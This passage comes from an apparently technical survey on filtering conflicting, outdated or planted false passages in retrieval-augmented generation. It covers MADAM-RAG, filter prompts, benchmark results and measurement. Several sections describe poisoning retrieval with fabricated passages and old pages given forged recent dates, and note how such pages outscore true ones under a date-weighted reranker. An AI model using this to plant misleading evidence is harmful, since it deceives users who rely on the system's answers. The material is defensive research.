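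Current language models also make many mistakes when asked directly for the type of conflict. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most accurate model in the study, named the right type for 70.0% of the queries. In a separate test, Khatri and colleagues took 96 queries whose results agreed and rewrote one result for each query to give a wrong answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash labelled 52.1% of the altered sets as misinformation, compared with 3.1% of the unaltered ones. A filter that deleted passages only from sets with this label would rarely remove a good passage but would leave about half of the isolated false claims in place.

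When removal is justified, the filter should remove as little as possible. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) reports that a model asked to judge a whole set of claims at once tends to discard too many. The paper's method first checks whether the set is consistent. If it isn't, the method splits the set repeatedly until it finds a minimal group of claims that can't all be true, removes a claim from that group, and checks again. This preserved substantially more valid claims than judging the whole set at once.

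### RAMDocs and MADAM-RAG

Search results can contain several right answers and a false one. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* introduces RAMDocs, a dataset of 500 ambiguous questions for this situation. Each question has one to three right answers (2.20 on average), and each right answer has one to three supporting documents. For each question, the researchers added up to two documents in which they had replaced the right answer with a plausible wrong one, and up to two irrelevant or low-quality ones. The average question has 5.53 documents, of which 3.84 support a right answer. A system scores a point only if its response includes every right answer and no wrong one.

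The same paper proposes MADAM-RAG, which deletes no documents:

1. Each document dᵢ goes to its own agent, a separate call to the language model. The agent answers the question q from that document alone, giving rᵢ = L(q, dᵢ).
2. An aggregator, which is another call to a language model, reads all the agents' answers and writes a combined answer y with an explanation e.
3. Each agent receives y and e along with its own document, and can revise its answer.
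4. The aggregator combines the answers again. The process stops when no agent changes its answer, or after three rounds.

In the Michael Jordan example, the agents with the 1963 and 1956 documents can both keep their answers because the aggregator can recognise that the documents describe different men. An agent whose document gives 1998 for the basketball player can't keep its answer on that basis. Processing each document in a separate call also prevents one document from influencing how the model reads another, which can help against planted passages.

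The table compares MADAM-RAG with Astute RAG and with putting all the documents into a single prompt. Astute RAG groups the documents and the model's own remembered answer by whether they agree, then answers from the most reliable group. FaithEval questions have one right answer and some false evidence, while AmbigDocs questions have several right answers and no planted errors.

| Model | Method | FaithEval | AmbigDocs | RAMDocs |
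|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Single prompt | 27.3% | 54.2% | 32.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Astute RAG | 37.1% | 46.8% | 31.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MADAM-RAG | 43.1% | 58.2% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Single prompt | 38.5% | 41.2% | 20.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Astute RAG | 44.6% | 39.8% | 20.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MADAM-RAG | 57.7% | 52.7% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Single prompt | 21.0% | 51.5% | 25.0% |
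| GPT-4o-mini | Astute RAG | 34.0% | 15.0% | 13.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | MADAM-RAG | 38.5% | 63.0% | 28.0% |

The Astute RAG rows are the best evidence here that choosing one side can make answers worse. With all three models, Astute RAG beat the single prompt on questions with one right answer and lost to it on questions with several. The loss was small for Qwen but large for GPT-4o-mini, whose score fell from 51.5% to 15.0%.

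MADAM-RAG scored highest throughout, but its advantage on RAMDocs was modest. With Llama, it answered only nine more of the 500 questions correctly than the single prompt. The aggregator seems to matter more than the debate. On FaithEval with Llama, the aggregator added 19.0 points and the extra rounds of debate added 5.3. On RAMDocs, the share of the system's answers that were correct rose only from 67.4% after one round to 68.6% after three, so a builder could reasonably start with one round.

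Uneven evidence made the task harder. In a subset of 200 questions with two right answers, the researchers kept one document for the first answer and increased the number for the second from one to three. The single prompt lost up to 8 points, because the model increasingly left out the answer with less support. MADAM-RAG's losses were smaller. In another subset, each of two right answers had one document, and the researchers added up to three documents promoting the same false answer. Performance fell by 46% for both alternatives. MADAM-RAG outperformed them but also got worse, so repeated falsehoods still have an effect when each document has its own agent.

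An independent test was much less favourable. Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, reimplemented MADAM-RAG with GPT-5-mini and ran it on 921 ordinary factual questions with no planted documents. It answered 56.6% correctly, compared with 92.0% for a single prompt, and gave no definite answer to 41.4%. Korn cautions that he followed the published code rather than the paper's description, so his agents read each other's full responses instead of the aggregator's summary. The questions may also have suited the method poorly, because each had ten passages, many of which probably didn't contain the answer, and a method designed to preserve several answers may hedge when there is only one.

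*X-MADAM-RAG* (2026) gives another reason for caution. This Chinese-English method, which also extracts an answer from each document, outperformed single model calls on a test derived from RAMDocs. But a program with only fixed rules got a perfect score on the same test, which means that the documents followed predictable templates. When the researchers made the text more natural, the method did worse than single model calls.

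### Reporting the disagreement, searching again or abstaining

A filter that keeps both sides can pass the type of conflict to the answering model. Cattan and colleagues found that giving models the correct type, with a description of the appropriate response, raised the share of appropriate responses by 24 points on average. The gain was 9 points when a model had to predict the type first.

Khatri and colleagues found a smaller benefit when they repeated the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash. One automated judge rated 87.9% of responses appropriate without conflict types, 91.6% with predicted types and 95.3% with correct ones. A second judge's ratings also improved with correct types, but not with predicted ones. With correct types, the improvement was concentrated in disputes and outdated information. Naming the type of conflict therefore seems worthwhile when the filter is confident about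 it, but a wrong label could easily make the model hedge about a settled fact.

Even when one passage is definitely wrong, keeping both can be better than removing the wrong one unreliably. Let C be the answering model's accuracy with only the correct passage, W its accuracy with only the wrong one, and B its accuracy with both. A filter that keeps the correct passage with probability p gives an accuracy of pC + (1 − p)W, so it beats keeping both only if

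p > (B − W) / (C − W)

*HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025) measured all three quantities on 920 pairs of contradictory health documents. The last column below gives the formula's result, with B averaged over both document orders.

| Answering model | Correct only (C) | Wrong only (W) | Both (B) | Filter must be right more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 64.5% | 87.8% | 71% |
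| GPT-4.1-mini | 95.5% | 42.3% | 81.1% | 73% |
| Meditron3-8B | 91.1% | 60.8% | 79.7% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.0% | 37.8% | 57.0% | 60% |

A filter that is right 65% of the time would therefore help the two smaller models and harm the two GPT models. This calculation assumes that the filter's mistakes are unrelated to how hard each question is for the answering model. Document order also mattered, unlike in the experiments described earlier. With both documents, GPT-4o's accuracy was 94.5% when the correct one came first and 81.1% when it came second.

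Searching again can provide evidence that the first set of passages lacked. Korn compared a single-search system with one in which GPT-5-mini could search repeatedly and open individual documents. For each question, he added one ordinary-looking passage with a wrong answer to the collection. When the search returned this passage for a question that the system had answered correctly without it, the single-search system gave the wrong answer 49.3% of the time, compared with 14.9% for the repeated-search system. Without false passages, the two were about equally accurate. The repeated searches probably helped, but the second system also controlled its own queries and could read documents more closely. When a question is ambiguous, such as one about Michael Jordan, it may be simpler to ask the user which person they mean.

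Abstaining makes sense when a wrong answer would be harmful and further searching hasn't helped. Korn ranks a response that presents both answers above one that gives none, because the user at least receives the right answer with a warning. He notes that the ranking could reverse in high-stakes settings, where a user might act on either answer.

Models are also poor at judging when to abstain. *The SMeL Test* found that they usually repeat a claim when their only relevant source is untrustworthy. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) found the opposite mistake in a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, which declined to answer every question when its context was irrelevant, even though it answered 83.7% correctly with no context. If a filter leaves only irrelevant passages, the system may do better to drop those too and let the model answer from memory, if the fact is old and well known.

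### Warning labels on medical evidence

Labelling a doubtful passage instead of deleting it lets the answering model still use the passage if the filter was wrong, but the label protects the user only if the answering model acts on it.

Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, tested this with altered medical evidence. They took 203 questions comparing treatments, and the clinical trials needed to answer them, and replaced the treatment's name with an invented word or the name of an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object or a toxic substance. In one case, a trial of a painkiller for children with ear infections became a trial of a "hammer", in which 7% of the hammer group were still in pain after 48 hours, compared with 25% of the placebo group. Nine models mostly drew the same conclusions from the altered trials as from the real ones.

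Mo and colleagues then had Gemini 2.5 Flash check the evidence for implausible, dangerous or false claims. The answering models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, received its verdict and a short description of any problem along with the evidence. They showed more awareness of the problem in their reasoning and chose "Uncertain" slightly more often, but they still tended to follow the evidence. Showing the models their own answers from memory had much the same effect.

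This counts against relying on labels with small models. A model can detect a problem with a passage and still use the passage, as Yu and colleagues also observed. Removing the passage beforehand prevents this.

Mo and colleagues' study gives some support for removal. The nine models chose "Uncertain" more often when asked the altered questions without the trials than with them. However, they often gave a lack of data as the reason and rarely stated outright that the treatment was implausible or dangerous. In free-form answers, GPT-5-mini sometimes invented a result. Because every trial for a question was altered, the comparison shows only what happens when removal leaves no evidence. The study didn't test the more usual case, in which a conflict filter has true passages to keep.

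The warning was also fairly weak. The prompt told the model to consider both the inspector's verdict and the evidence, but didn't tell it to disregard flagged claims. Some apparent failures may have been sensible readings of a strange text. In one response, for example, Qwen guessed that "hammer" meant ibuprofen.

Both answering models are small and date from 2024, and larger ones may respond very differently to labels. When Shah and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a single incorrect line from a record of replacements, it missed nearly all the outdated citations that it had caught without that line. For a model like that, the greater danger may be relying too much on a wrong label. A builder can test the answering model on the same flagged passages, including some flagged by mistake, and compare its answers when the passages are unmarked, labelled or removed.

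## Choosing and instructing the filtering model

Hu and colleagues published a procedure for choosing which passages to remove, and it is short enough to use as a template. Most of the design choices below are ways to change it.

### A template in two calls

The procedure gives every document a number and then works as follows:

1. The model receives the question, the year for which the answer should hold, and all the documents. The prompt asks which documents to keep.
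2. A program reads the numbers from the model's reply and ignores duplicates and numbers that match no document.
3. If no valid number is left, the program restores the full set.
4. In a second call, the same model answers from the documents that remain.

With I for the set of valid numbers in the reply, the answering model receives

C′ = {Pᵢ : i ∈ I} if I is not empty, and C′ = C otherwise

The prompt tells the model to keep documents that directly satisfy the complete information need and to remove those that are irrelevant, fail any requirement in the question, or contain untrustworthy information. If several documents satisfy the same need, the model should keep the latest valid information and remove superseded versions. The prompt sets no limit on how many documents to keep and tells the model not to answer the question.

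The answering model receives the documents' original text, so the filter can lose information but can't introduce new errors, as it could by summarizing them. Forbidding the filter to answer the question may also help, since a model that has already settled on an answer could keep only the documents that agree with it.

Hu and colleagues intended their rule about the latest information for facts that change quickly, and it doesn't suit settled facts like the result of the 2003 season. If a collection contains settled facts, the prompt should limit the rule to facts that change and tell the model to keep both sides of a conflict when it can't decide between them.

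The template also has the model list the documents to keep, so the filter drops any document the model omits by mistake. If the model listed the documents to *remove* instead, a document omitted by mistake would stay in. That seems the better default for a conflict filter, which should normally keep most of the documents.

### The TREKBENCH-CTRL trial

Hu and colleagues tested the template on TREKBENCH-CTRL, which uses the same 144 questions as TREKBENCH-WILD but gives every model a fixed set of documents. The gold documents are always included. The distractors come in four settings:

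- **Outdated:** up to 20 real pages that are older than the gold documents and support a different answer.
- **Outdated and off-scope:** up to 10 outdated pages and 10 real pages that answer a neighbouring question, such as one about the United States instead of the world.
- **Untrustworthy, sources visible:** up to 10 pages from the previous setting, 5 old pages with new dates, and 5 fabrications. The altered pages have addresses that look suspicious.
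- **Untrustworthy, sources hidden:** the same documents in the same order, without any addresses.

The sets averaged 14 to 20 distractors and 41,000 to 64,000 tokens, depending on the setting and the source of the questions.

They compared filtering with two other methods. The reranker multiplies a relevance score by a weight for the date,

w = 2^(−(Δ/365)²)

where Δ is the number of days between the document's date and the end of the year in question. It keeps the ten documents with the highest products. The structured method has the model extract a piece of evidence and a candidate answer from every document. A second call compares these records and chooses an answer.

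| Model | Method | Outdated | Outdated and off-scope | Untrustworthy, sources visible | Untrustworthy, sources hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini (gold only: 70.8%) | All documents | 64.6% | 55.6% | 43.1% | 34.0% |
| | Reranking | 62.5% | 54.9% | 40.3% | 33.3% |
| | Filtering | 62.5% | 52.8% | 57.6% | 43.1% |
| | Structured evidence | 62.5% | 56.9% | 35.4% | 34.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B (gold only: 70.1%) | All documents | 63.9% | 61.8% | 43.1% | 34.7% |
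| | Reranking | 63.2% | 56.3% | 36.8% | 37.5% |
| | Filtering | 64.6% | 58.3% | 59.0% | 43.1% |
| | Structured evidence | 58.3% | 60.4% | 42.4% | 35.4% |

Filtering helped only when the set contained untrustworthy documents. It added 21 correct answers for GPT-5.4-mini and 23 for Qwen when sources were visible, and 13 and 12 when they were hidden. In the two settings with only real pages, the change ranged from one more correct answer to five fewer, which could easily be due to chance. Hu and colleagues tested the differences between settings for statistical significance, but not the differences between methods.

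The filter also seems to depend heavily on the web addresses. Hiding them lowered accuracy with the filter by 14.5 points for GPT-5.4-mini and 15.9 for Qwen, compared with 9.1 and 8.4 without it. Some of the gain with visible sources probably came from rejecting addresses like "totally-real-news.info", which a simple list of trusted sites would also do. The results with hidden sources better show what the filter can learn from the text and dates. In that setting, it recovered about a quarter of the accuracy lost to the distractors.

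The reranker fails when old pages have new dates because its formula gives more weight to recent dates. A correct page dated exactly a year before the end of the year in question has a weight of 0.5. An outdated page with a forged date in early December of that year has a weight of about 0.99, so at equal relevance it scores about twice as high.

The structured method may have done poorly simply because the published extraction prompt has no field for a document's date or source, so the second call may not have received the clues it needed. Hiding the addresses barely changed this method's score with GPT-5.4-mini (35.4% and 34.7%), as one would expect if they never reached the second call. But Qwen's score fell by seven points, so this can't be the whole explanation. A builder trying structured evidence should add both fields before giving up on it.

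The results for GLM-4.7-Flash, the third model, are hard to interpret because one of the paper's tables gives 19.8% for filtering with visible sources and another gives 41.4%. The scores on the three groups of questions are consistent with 24 correct answers in both tables, out of 121 in the first and 58 in the second. The totals would differ this way if GLM failed to give a usable answer to 63 of the 64 SealQA questions and only the first table counted those failures as wrong. Its score without a filter, 34.8%, fits 32 correct answers out of 92, so it apparently leaves out failed runs too. If so, filtering gave fewer correct answers in total but a higher share of correct answers among the usable ones. The drop from 34.8% to 19.8% would then indicate that GLM often failed to complete the procedure, not necessarily that it chose the wrong documents.

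### The same model or a different one

The trial used one model for both calls, so the gains must come from giving that model a different task rather than from a second model's knowledge. This strongly favors trying a separate call to the existing model before paying for another one, which would also add another supplier and its own faults. The trial doesn't show whether a different filtering model would have done better.

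Using a different model as the filter helps to the extent that it catches the passages that would mislead the answering model. Suppose 30 of 100 false passages would mislead the answering model, and the filter misses 20 of the 100. If the filter's misses are unrelated to the answering model's mistakes, it will miss about 6 of those 30. But if the two models have similar training data, they may accept the same falsehoods, and 15 of the filter's 20 misses could be among the 30. The system would then make 15 errors instead of 6, even though the filter catches 80% of false passages in both cases. A less accurate filter that misses 30 of the 100 at random would leave only about 9 errors.

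A builder should therefore collect the false passages that change the answering model's answers, measure what share of them each candidate filter misses, and choose a filter on that basis rather than by overall accuracy.

Some evidence suggests that blind spots overlap when two models know the same things. *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced MISBENCH, a benchmark with over 10 million machine-written passages based on facts from Wikidata and an existing question set. The researchers first checked whether a model could answer a question unaided, then gave it one false passage and asked whether the passage was misinformation. The table shows how often the models correctly answered yes for passages with a single wrong fact, and for "semantic" passages, which also change the subject's description to fit the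 false claim.

| Model | Wrong fact, model knew the answer | Wrong fact, model didn't know | Semantic, model knew the answer | Semantic, model didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.4% | 88.2% | 94.0% | 89.3% |
| Llama3-70B | 75.1% | 64.7% | 64.1% | 52.8% |
| Llama3-8B | 19.2% | 16.9% | 13.7% | 9.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 57.2% | 43.8% | 57.5% | 35.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.9% | 58.7% | 71.2% | 56.8% |
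| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.2% | 9.5% | 16.1% | 7.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 73.5% | 67.3% | 63.7% | 52.1% |

Every model caught fewer false passages on questions it couldn't answer from its own knowledge. An answering model with the same knowledge also needs the most help on those questions. But the drop was modest for most models, so even a filter with the same gaps in knowledge could catch some falsehoods by detecting inconsistencies in the text.

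Related models may also represent truth and falsehood in similar ways. Yu, Zhang and Feng (2024), in *Truth-Aware Context Selection*, trained small classifiers to recognise false statements from the internal activations of Llama 2-Chat 7B. The same classifiers raised the score of Vicuna, another model built on Llama 2, from 27.4% to 37.7% on one test. Classifiers trained on Vicuna's own activations raised it to 41%. This is only indirect evidence about errors, but it suggests that a filter from a different model family is more likely to make mistakes independent of the answering model's than a filter from the same family.

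A second model is most likely to help when it has something the answering model lacks, such as more recent training data, better knowledge of the subject, or access to the system's records of dates and sources.

### Small or large

A model's size and general knowledge don't reliably predict how well it will filter documents. A small model is cheaper and faster, and a company can run it on its own machines. A large one usually has more factual knowledge and is better at comparing long documents.

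Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, measured how seven models weigh evidence against memory. Each model judged whether a claim was true, first from memory and then with evidence. The correction rate, CR, is the share of wrong verdicts that correct evidence fixed. The persistence rate, PR, is the share of right verdicts that survived false evidence. They combined the two as

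margin = CR + PR − 1

A positive margin means that correct evidence fixes the model's mistakes more often than false evidence misleads it. The margin is the sum of two parts, one for verdicts that were the same in every repeated run and one for verdicts that varied. For DeepSeek-V3, the margin is (0.408 + 0.717 − 1) + (0.670 + 0.441 − 1) = 0.235.

In a separate test, the models judged claims about events after their training ended. All the claims were true, and the models had got each one wrong from memory. This time they had correct evidence.

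| Model | Right from memory | Right after false evidence | Margin | New true claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 64.2% | 45.1% | +0.235 | 57.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.0% | 33.0% | +0.085 | 26.4% |
| Phi-4 | 42.3% | 20.8% | −0.004 | 24.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 87.7% | 44.7% | −0.115 | 88.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 14.7% | 9.1% | −0.190 | 36.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.5% | 25.3% | −0.521 | 56.0% |
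| Llama3-8B | 61.3% | 18.8% | −0.661 | 97.3% |

The second column counts only verdicts that were also right from memory. Qwen3-32B was right from memory far more often than DeepSeek-V3, but false evidence brought it down to about the same level.

Llama3-8B does very well in the last column and very badly in the one before it, probably because it tends to believe what it reads. Phi-4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash are more resistant to false evidence but rejected about three quarters of the new true claims, so as filters they could remove a lot of correct news. A builder should look at both columns, because every claim in the test of new claims was true and a credulous model would score well on it. The models acted as fact-checkers here, and they may behave somewhat differently when asked to sort passages.

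Within the Llama 3 family, a larger model seemed to help. Across models with 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, the margin rose with size and reached 0.50 for the largest. Persistence, however, fell between the 3B and 8B models before recovering at 70B.

The MISBENCH scores appear to contradict this, because Qwen2.5-3B caught more false passages than Qwen2.5-72B. But every passage in that test was false, so a model that called everything misinformation would have scored 100%. The 3B model may have just been more likely to label any passage false. Peng and colleagues conclude that larger models are generally better at this task, which their results support for Llama 3 but not for Qwen2.5. Because the test included no true passages, the results for either family don't show which model would make the better filter.

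Most of these models are also well behind current ones. In the more recent TREKBENCH-CTRL trial, Qwen3.8-27B gained as much from filtering as GPT-5.4-mini did. An open model with 27 billion parameters can therefore filter document sets of around 50,000 tokens, but the evidence that much smaller models can do so is weak.

### One passage at a time or the whole set

Judging passages separately keeps one passage from influencing how the model judges another, but the model can then compare each passage only with what it learned in training.

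In an early test, Yu and colleagues gave Llama 2-Chat 7B one statement for each of the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions. About half of the statements were true. When asked whether each statement correctly answered its question, the model labeled 85 true and 684 false, and gave no verdict on the other 48. Even if all 133 statements it didn't reject were true, it wrongly rejected about two thirds of the true ones.

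They then had the model answer the questions, with two options each, after removing statements in various ways.

| Statements that the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All | 49.1% |
| None | 56.8% |
| A random half | 56.2% |
| Those it had called true | 56.4% |
| Those that the classifiers rated as true | 60.6–62.5% |
| Those that were actually true | 72.5% |

Filtering by the model's own verdicts was no better than removing everything or half at random. Classifiers trained on its internal activations did better, which suggests that the model contained information about truth that wasn't reflected in its replies. Training the classifiers took about two minutes.

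They still aren't an easy replacement for a prompt, because they need access to the model's internals, which a paid interface doesn't usually provide. They also learned from 408 questions in TruthfulQA, the dataset that supplied the test questions, so they may have partly learned what its false answers look like. The result is useful mainly as a warning to count the true passages a filter rejects, because otherwise a filter that rejects nearly everything will appear to stop misinformation very well.

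#### Giving the model something to compare

Peng and colleagues found that models given only a false passage kept to their correct answers less than 20% of the time. They did better when they also had a true passage, which they generally favoured, and larger models favoured it more strongly. Part of this improvement is unsurprising, since the true passage contained the right answer, which the models already knew.

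When only one passage is available, the Reconstruct to Discriminate method creates a second one to compare it with. The system identifies the passage's main subject and looks up that subject's description on Wikipedia. The model then uses the description to write its own evidence about the subject, compares this evidence with the passage, and picks the one more likely to be misinformation. For P3, it might look up the 2003 WNBA Finals and write a short account to compare with the claim that the Sparks won.

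Llama3-8B's detection rate for passages with a single wrong fact rose from 18.2% to 70.7%. Adding the Wikipedia description without the comparison raised it only to 23.2%. Gemma2-2B improved from 34.7% to 82.7%, while Qwen2.5-14B improved only from 63.6% to 71.2% and got slightly worse on some other kinds of false passage.

These gains probably overstate the benefit, because the new task makes the model choose which of two texts is more suspect, and the original passage was always the false one. A model that chose at random would score 50%, well above Llama3-8B's starting point, and one that always picked the original would score 100%. Real search results contain mostly true passages, and a forced choice could flag many of them. The prompt should at least let the model answer that neither text is false.

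The method also works only if Wikipedia covers the subject, which rules out most private facts. In a RAG system, the other passages already provide a comparison without extra work, so it makes sense to use them first and use reconstruction only for a passage that has nothing to compare it with.

With this template, the model judges the whole set in one call, so it can compare passages directly, but one planted passage can affect how it judges the rest. A compromise is to group the passages by candidate answer and give the filter only the groups that disagree. In the WNBA example, the filter would receive P1, P2 and P3, while P4 and P5 would stay in the set without being judged.

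### Whole passages or sentences

Removing a whole passage is simple and leaves the rest of the text intact, but a long page with one false date may also be the only source for several true facts. Removing only the false sentence would keep those facts, but it could leave a misleading fragment or remove the one detail that showed the page was unreliable.

Yu and colleagues tested two versions that hide text in units smaller than a passage. The sentence-level version hides whole sentences from the model. The token-level version can hide single tokens, but it averages scores over a few neighbouring tokens so that the model doesn't receive broken words. With one statement per question, the token-level version was more accurate for Llama 2-Chat (62.5% against 60.6%), and the sentence-level version was slightly more accurate for Mistral-7B (78.1% against 77.1%). The statements were very short,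 so these results are weak evidence about long pages.

Sun and colleagues tested a prompted version of the idea, in which a language model filters the evidence before giving its verdict on a claim. They averaged its accuracy with correct and with incorrect evidence:

| Model | Filter the evidence | Judge the evidence, then use it or answer from memory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 49.3% | 61.1% |
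| Qwen3-32B | 48.5% | 61.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.3% | 47.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.5% | 19.0% |
| Llama3-8B | 31.6% | 58.1% |

The verdict was either "support" or "refute", so guessing would score about 50%, and filtering didn't beat that with any model. Even with correct evidence, GPT-4o-mini was right only 54.0% of the time after filtering. An all-or-nothing decision about the evidence did better with every model in the table except Mistral-7B. (Phi-4's scores are missing here because two of its three filtering figures are the same as Qwen3-32B's, which may be a copying error.)

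Detailed filtering by prompt did poorly here, but the setting was unfavourable. For each claim, the evidence was either all correct or all deliberately false, and Sun and colleagues excluded conflicts within it. The filter therefore had no true passages to compare with the false ones. Until someone tests sentence removal on mixed passages with current models, removing whole passages is the safer default. Shorter passages are a simple way to lose less text per mistake.

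### Keep or drop, or a score

The filtering model can reply with "keep" or "drop", which is easy to parse and to check by hand. It can instead return a score, which lets the builder change how strict the filter is without rewriting the prompt, and send uncertain passages to a better model.

The right threshold depends on how much of the collection is true. Yu and colleagues used 0.5 on TruthfulQA, where half the statements were true, and 0.2 on ConflictQA, where about four fifths were. They measured how often Llama 2-Chat corrected a wrong answer after receiving a true statement, and how often it kept a right answer after receiving a false one. The sentence-level filter changed these rates as follows:

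| Dataset | Threshold | Corrected by true statements | Kept despite false statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.5 | 76.3% → 43.7% | 13.7% → 74.9% |
| ConflictQA | 0.2 | 97.4% → 83.9% | 12.2% → 58.7% |

On TruthfulQA, filtering protected against false statements but lost nearly half of the benefit from true ones. The lower threshold used on ConflictQA kept more of that benefit but provided less protection. The lower threshold is the natural starting point for a collection that is mostly true.

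*MAIN-RAG* (Chang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) sets a separate score threshold for each question. For each retrieved passage, one model call answers the question from that passage alone, and another judges whether the passage supports answering the question. The passage's score is the log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No" in the second call. The threshold is the average score of the retrieved passages, and the filter drops passages that score below it.

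Suppose the five WNBA passages have these scores:

| Passage | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 4.0 | 5.0 | 4.5 | −2.0 | 1.0 |

The average is 12.5/5 = 2.5, so the filter keeps P1, P2 and P3 and drops the other two. The builder can make the filter more lenient by subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation, about 2.6 here, from the average. Subtracting one standard deviation lowers the threshold to about −0.1, so the filter also keeps P5.

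An adaptive threshold helps when passages for one question generally score higher than those for another, since a fixed threshold could keep everything for the first question and nothing for the second. But a threshold set at the average score only compares the passages with each other. It drops the two lowest of five good passages scoring 4.7, 4.8, 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1, and keeps the best of five useless ones scoring between −5 and −1.

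Like any relevance filter, this one keeps P3, and any threshold that removed P3 would also remove P1. A conflict filter needs to score something other than relevance, such as the probability that a passage makes the false claim in a particular contradiction.

### When nothing survives

The template restores the full set if the filter keeps nothing. This is sensible in TREKBENCH-CTRL, because the gold documents are always there and an empty result must be a mistake. In a live system, the search may have returned only bad passages. The filter would then be right to reject them all, but they would all still go to the answering model.

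An empty result can also mean that the program couldn't read the reply. The template treats this like a deliberate rejection, but the filter hasn't made any judgement about the passages. The program should instead repeat the call and, if the second reply is also unreadable, restore the full set.

After the filtering model deliberately rejects the passages, the system can restore them, answer from memory, search again or abstain. Whether restoring them works better than answering from memory depends on the answering model. In the setting with hidden sources, GPT-5.4-mini answered 34.0% of the questions correctly with all the documents and 35.4% of the same questions with none, so restoring the set would gain nothing on average, even with the gold documents in it. Qwen3.8-27B scored 34.7% with the documents and 16.7% without them, so restoring them would be much better for that model.

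Those figures assume that the search found the gold documents. If it may have missed them, it is better to search again first, ideally with a query about the fact the rejected passages disputed. If no usable passages remain after the second search either, the system can still answer from memory or abstain.

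## Measuring what the filter gains and what it costs

It makes sense to measure a filter's effects in the order they occur: which passages it removes, how the answers change, and how much time and expense it adds. Counting the removed passages helps explain a change in the answers, but the answers still have to be measured directly.

### Counting the passages

The two basic measures are the share of false passages the filter removes and the share of gold passages it removes. Counting the sets that lose *every* gold passage also helps, since losing P1 from the WNBA example does little harm while P2 remains.

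Someone has to label passages as true or false to get these counts, and for a live collection that usually means labelling a sample. The sample should include passages that the filter kept, and the count from each group has to be scaled up to the group's full size. Suppose a filter removes 100 of 1,000 passages. The builder checks all 100 and finds 60 false ones, then checks 100 of the 900 kept passages and finds 5 false ones. The kept passages then include about 45 false ones, so the filter caught 60 of 105, or 57%. Adding up the two samples without scaling would give 60 of 65, or 92%.

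Overall agreement with human labels is a poor substitute for the two rates. *RARE* (2026), a benchmark for searching collections of very similar documents, used a language model to reject faulty test items, and eight researchers checked 480 of its decisions. At one of the two stages, the model's decisions matched theirs on 75.4% of the items, but only 57.5% of the items it rejected were faulty. That precision is acceptable when building a benchmark, where discarding a good item does little harm. A conflict filter with the same precision would remove about three true passages for every four false ones.

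In SafeRAG, Liang and colleagues combine the two rates in a score called retrieval accuracy. Applied to a filter, it is

RA = (share of gold passages kept + share of attack passages removed) / 2

Averaging the two rates gives a filter that keeps everything a score of (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, the same as one that removes everything, so the rates are more informative separately.

### Why passage scores can mislead

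Some passages affect the answer far more than others. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MISLEADQA*, measured this with 959 multiple-choice questions, each of which had "Insufficient information" as one of its five options. They wrote three short passages for every question. For a question about Nebraska's minimum wage on 1 January 1997, the passages were:

- a gold passage, which gives $4.25
- a false passage, which gives $5.15 for the same date
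- an out-of-scope passage, which correctly gives $5.15 for 1 January 1998

Both misleading passages lead to the same wrong answer, so comparing their effects shows how much more harm a false passage does than a true one about something else. Six open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters answered every question with no passages, with each passage alone, and with the gold passage plus one of the others, in both orders. The table gives averages across the models for questions they answered correctly with no passages. The last two rows also leave out the few questions that a model got wrong with the gold passage alone.

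| Passages given | Correct | Gave the misleading answer | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope only | 56.8% | 29.3% | 12.2% |
| False only | 17.9% | 75.4% | 6.4% |
| Gold and out-of-scope | 98.8% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Gold and false | 77.1% | 21.0% | 1.7% |

When the gold passage is present, removing the out-of-scope passage can add only about 1 point of accuracy, while removing the false one can add about 23. A filter could therefore remove many unsuitable passages and barely change the answers. If the search has missed the gold passage, removing the out-of-scope passage helps much more.

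The order of the passages also affected accuracy. When the models saw both the gold and false passages, they were right 95.2% of the time if the gold passage came first and 58.9% if the false one did. By the formula given earlier for removing one side of a conflict, a filter that keeps only one of the two passages has to be right more than 94% of the time to help when the gold passage comes first, but only more than 50% when the false one does. A filter that is right 80% of the time would therefore help when the false passage comes first and do harm when the gold one does. Because the passages came after the question, the first passage was also the closest to it, and Wang and colleagues can't tell whether being first or being close to the question caused the effect.

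These effects may be smaller in practice, because the models answered with a single letter and no reasoning, and none was a large commercial model. On the other hand, every out-of-scope passage included an explicit date, place or subject, which real pages often lack.

Passage scores can also be misleading if a later step discards passages. *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* (2026) examined a relevance filter that kept 1,096 of 1,192 candidate passages for 75 questions. The next step dropped passages to fit a limited space, so 291 reached the answering model, compared with 292 without the filter. For 74 of the 75 questions, the model received the same prompt either way. A builder should count the passages in the final prompt as well as those that leave the filter.

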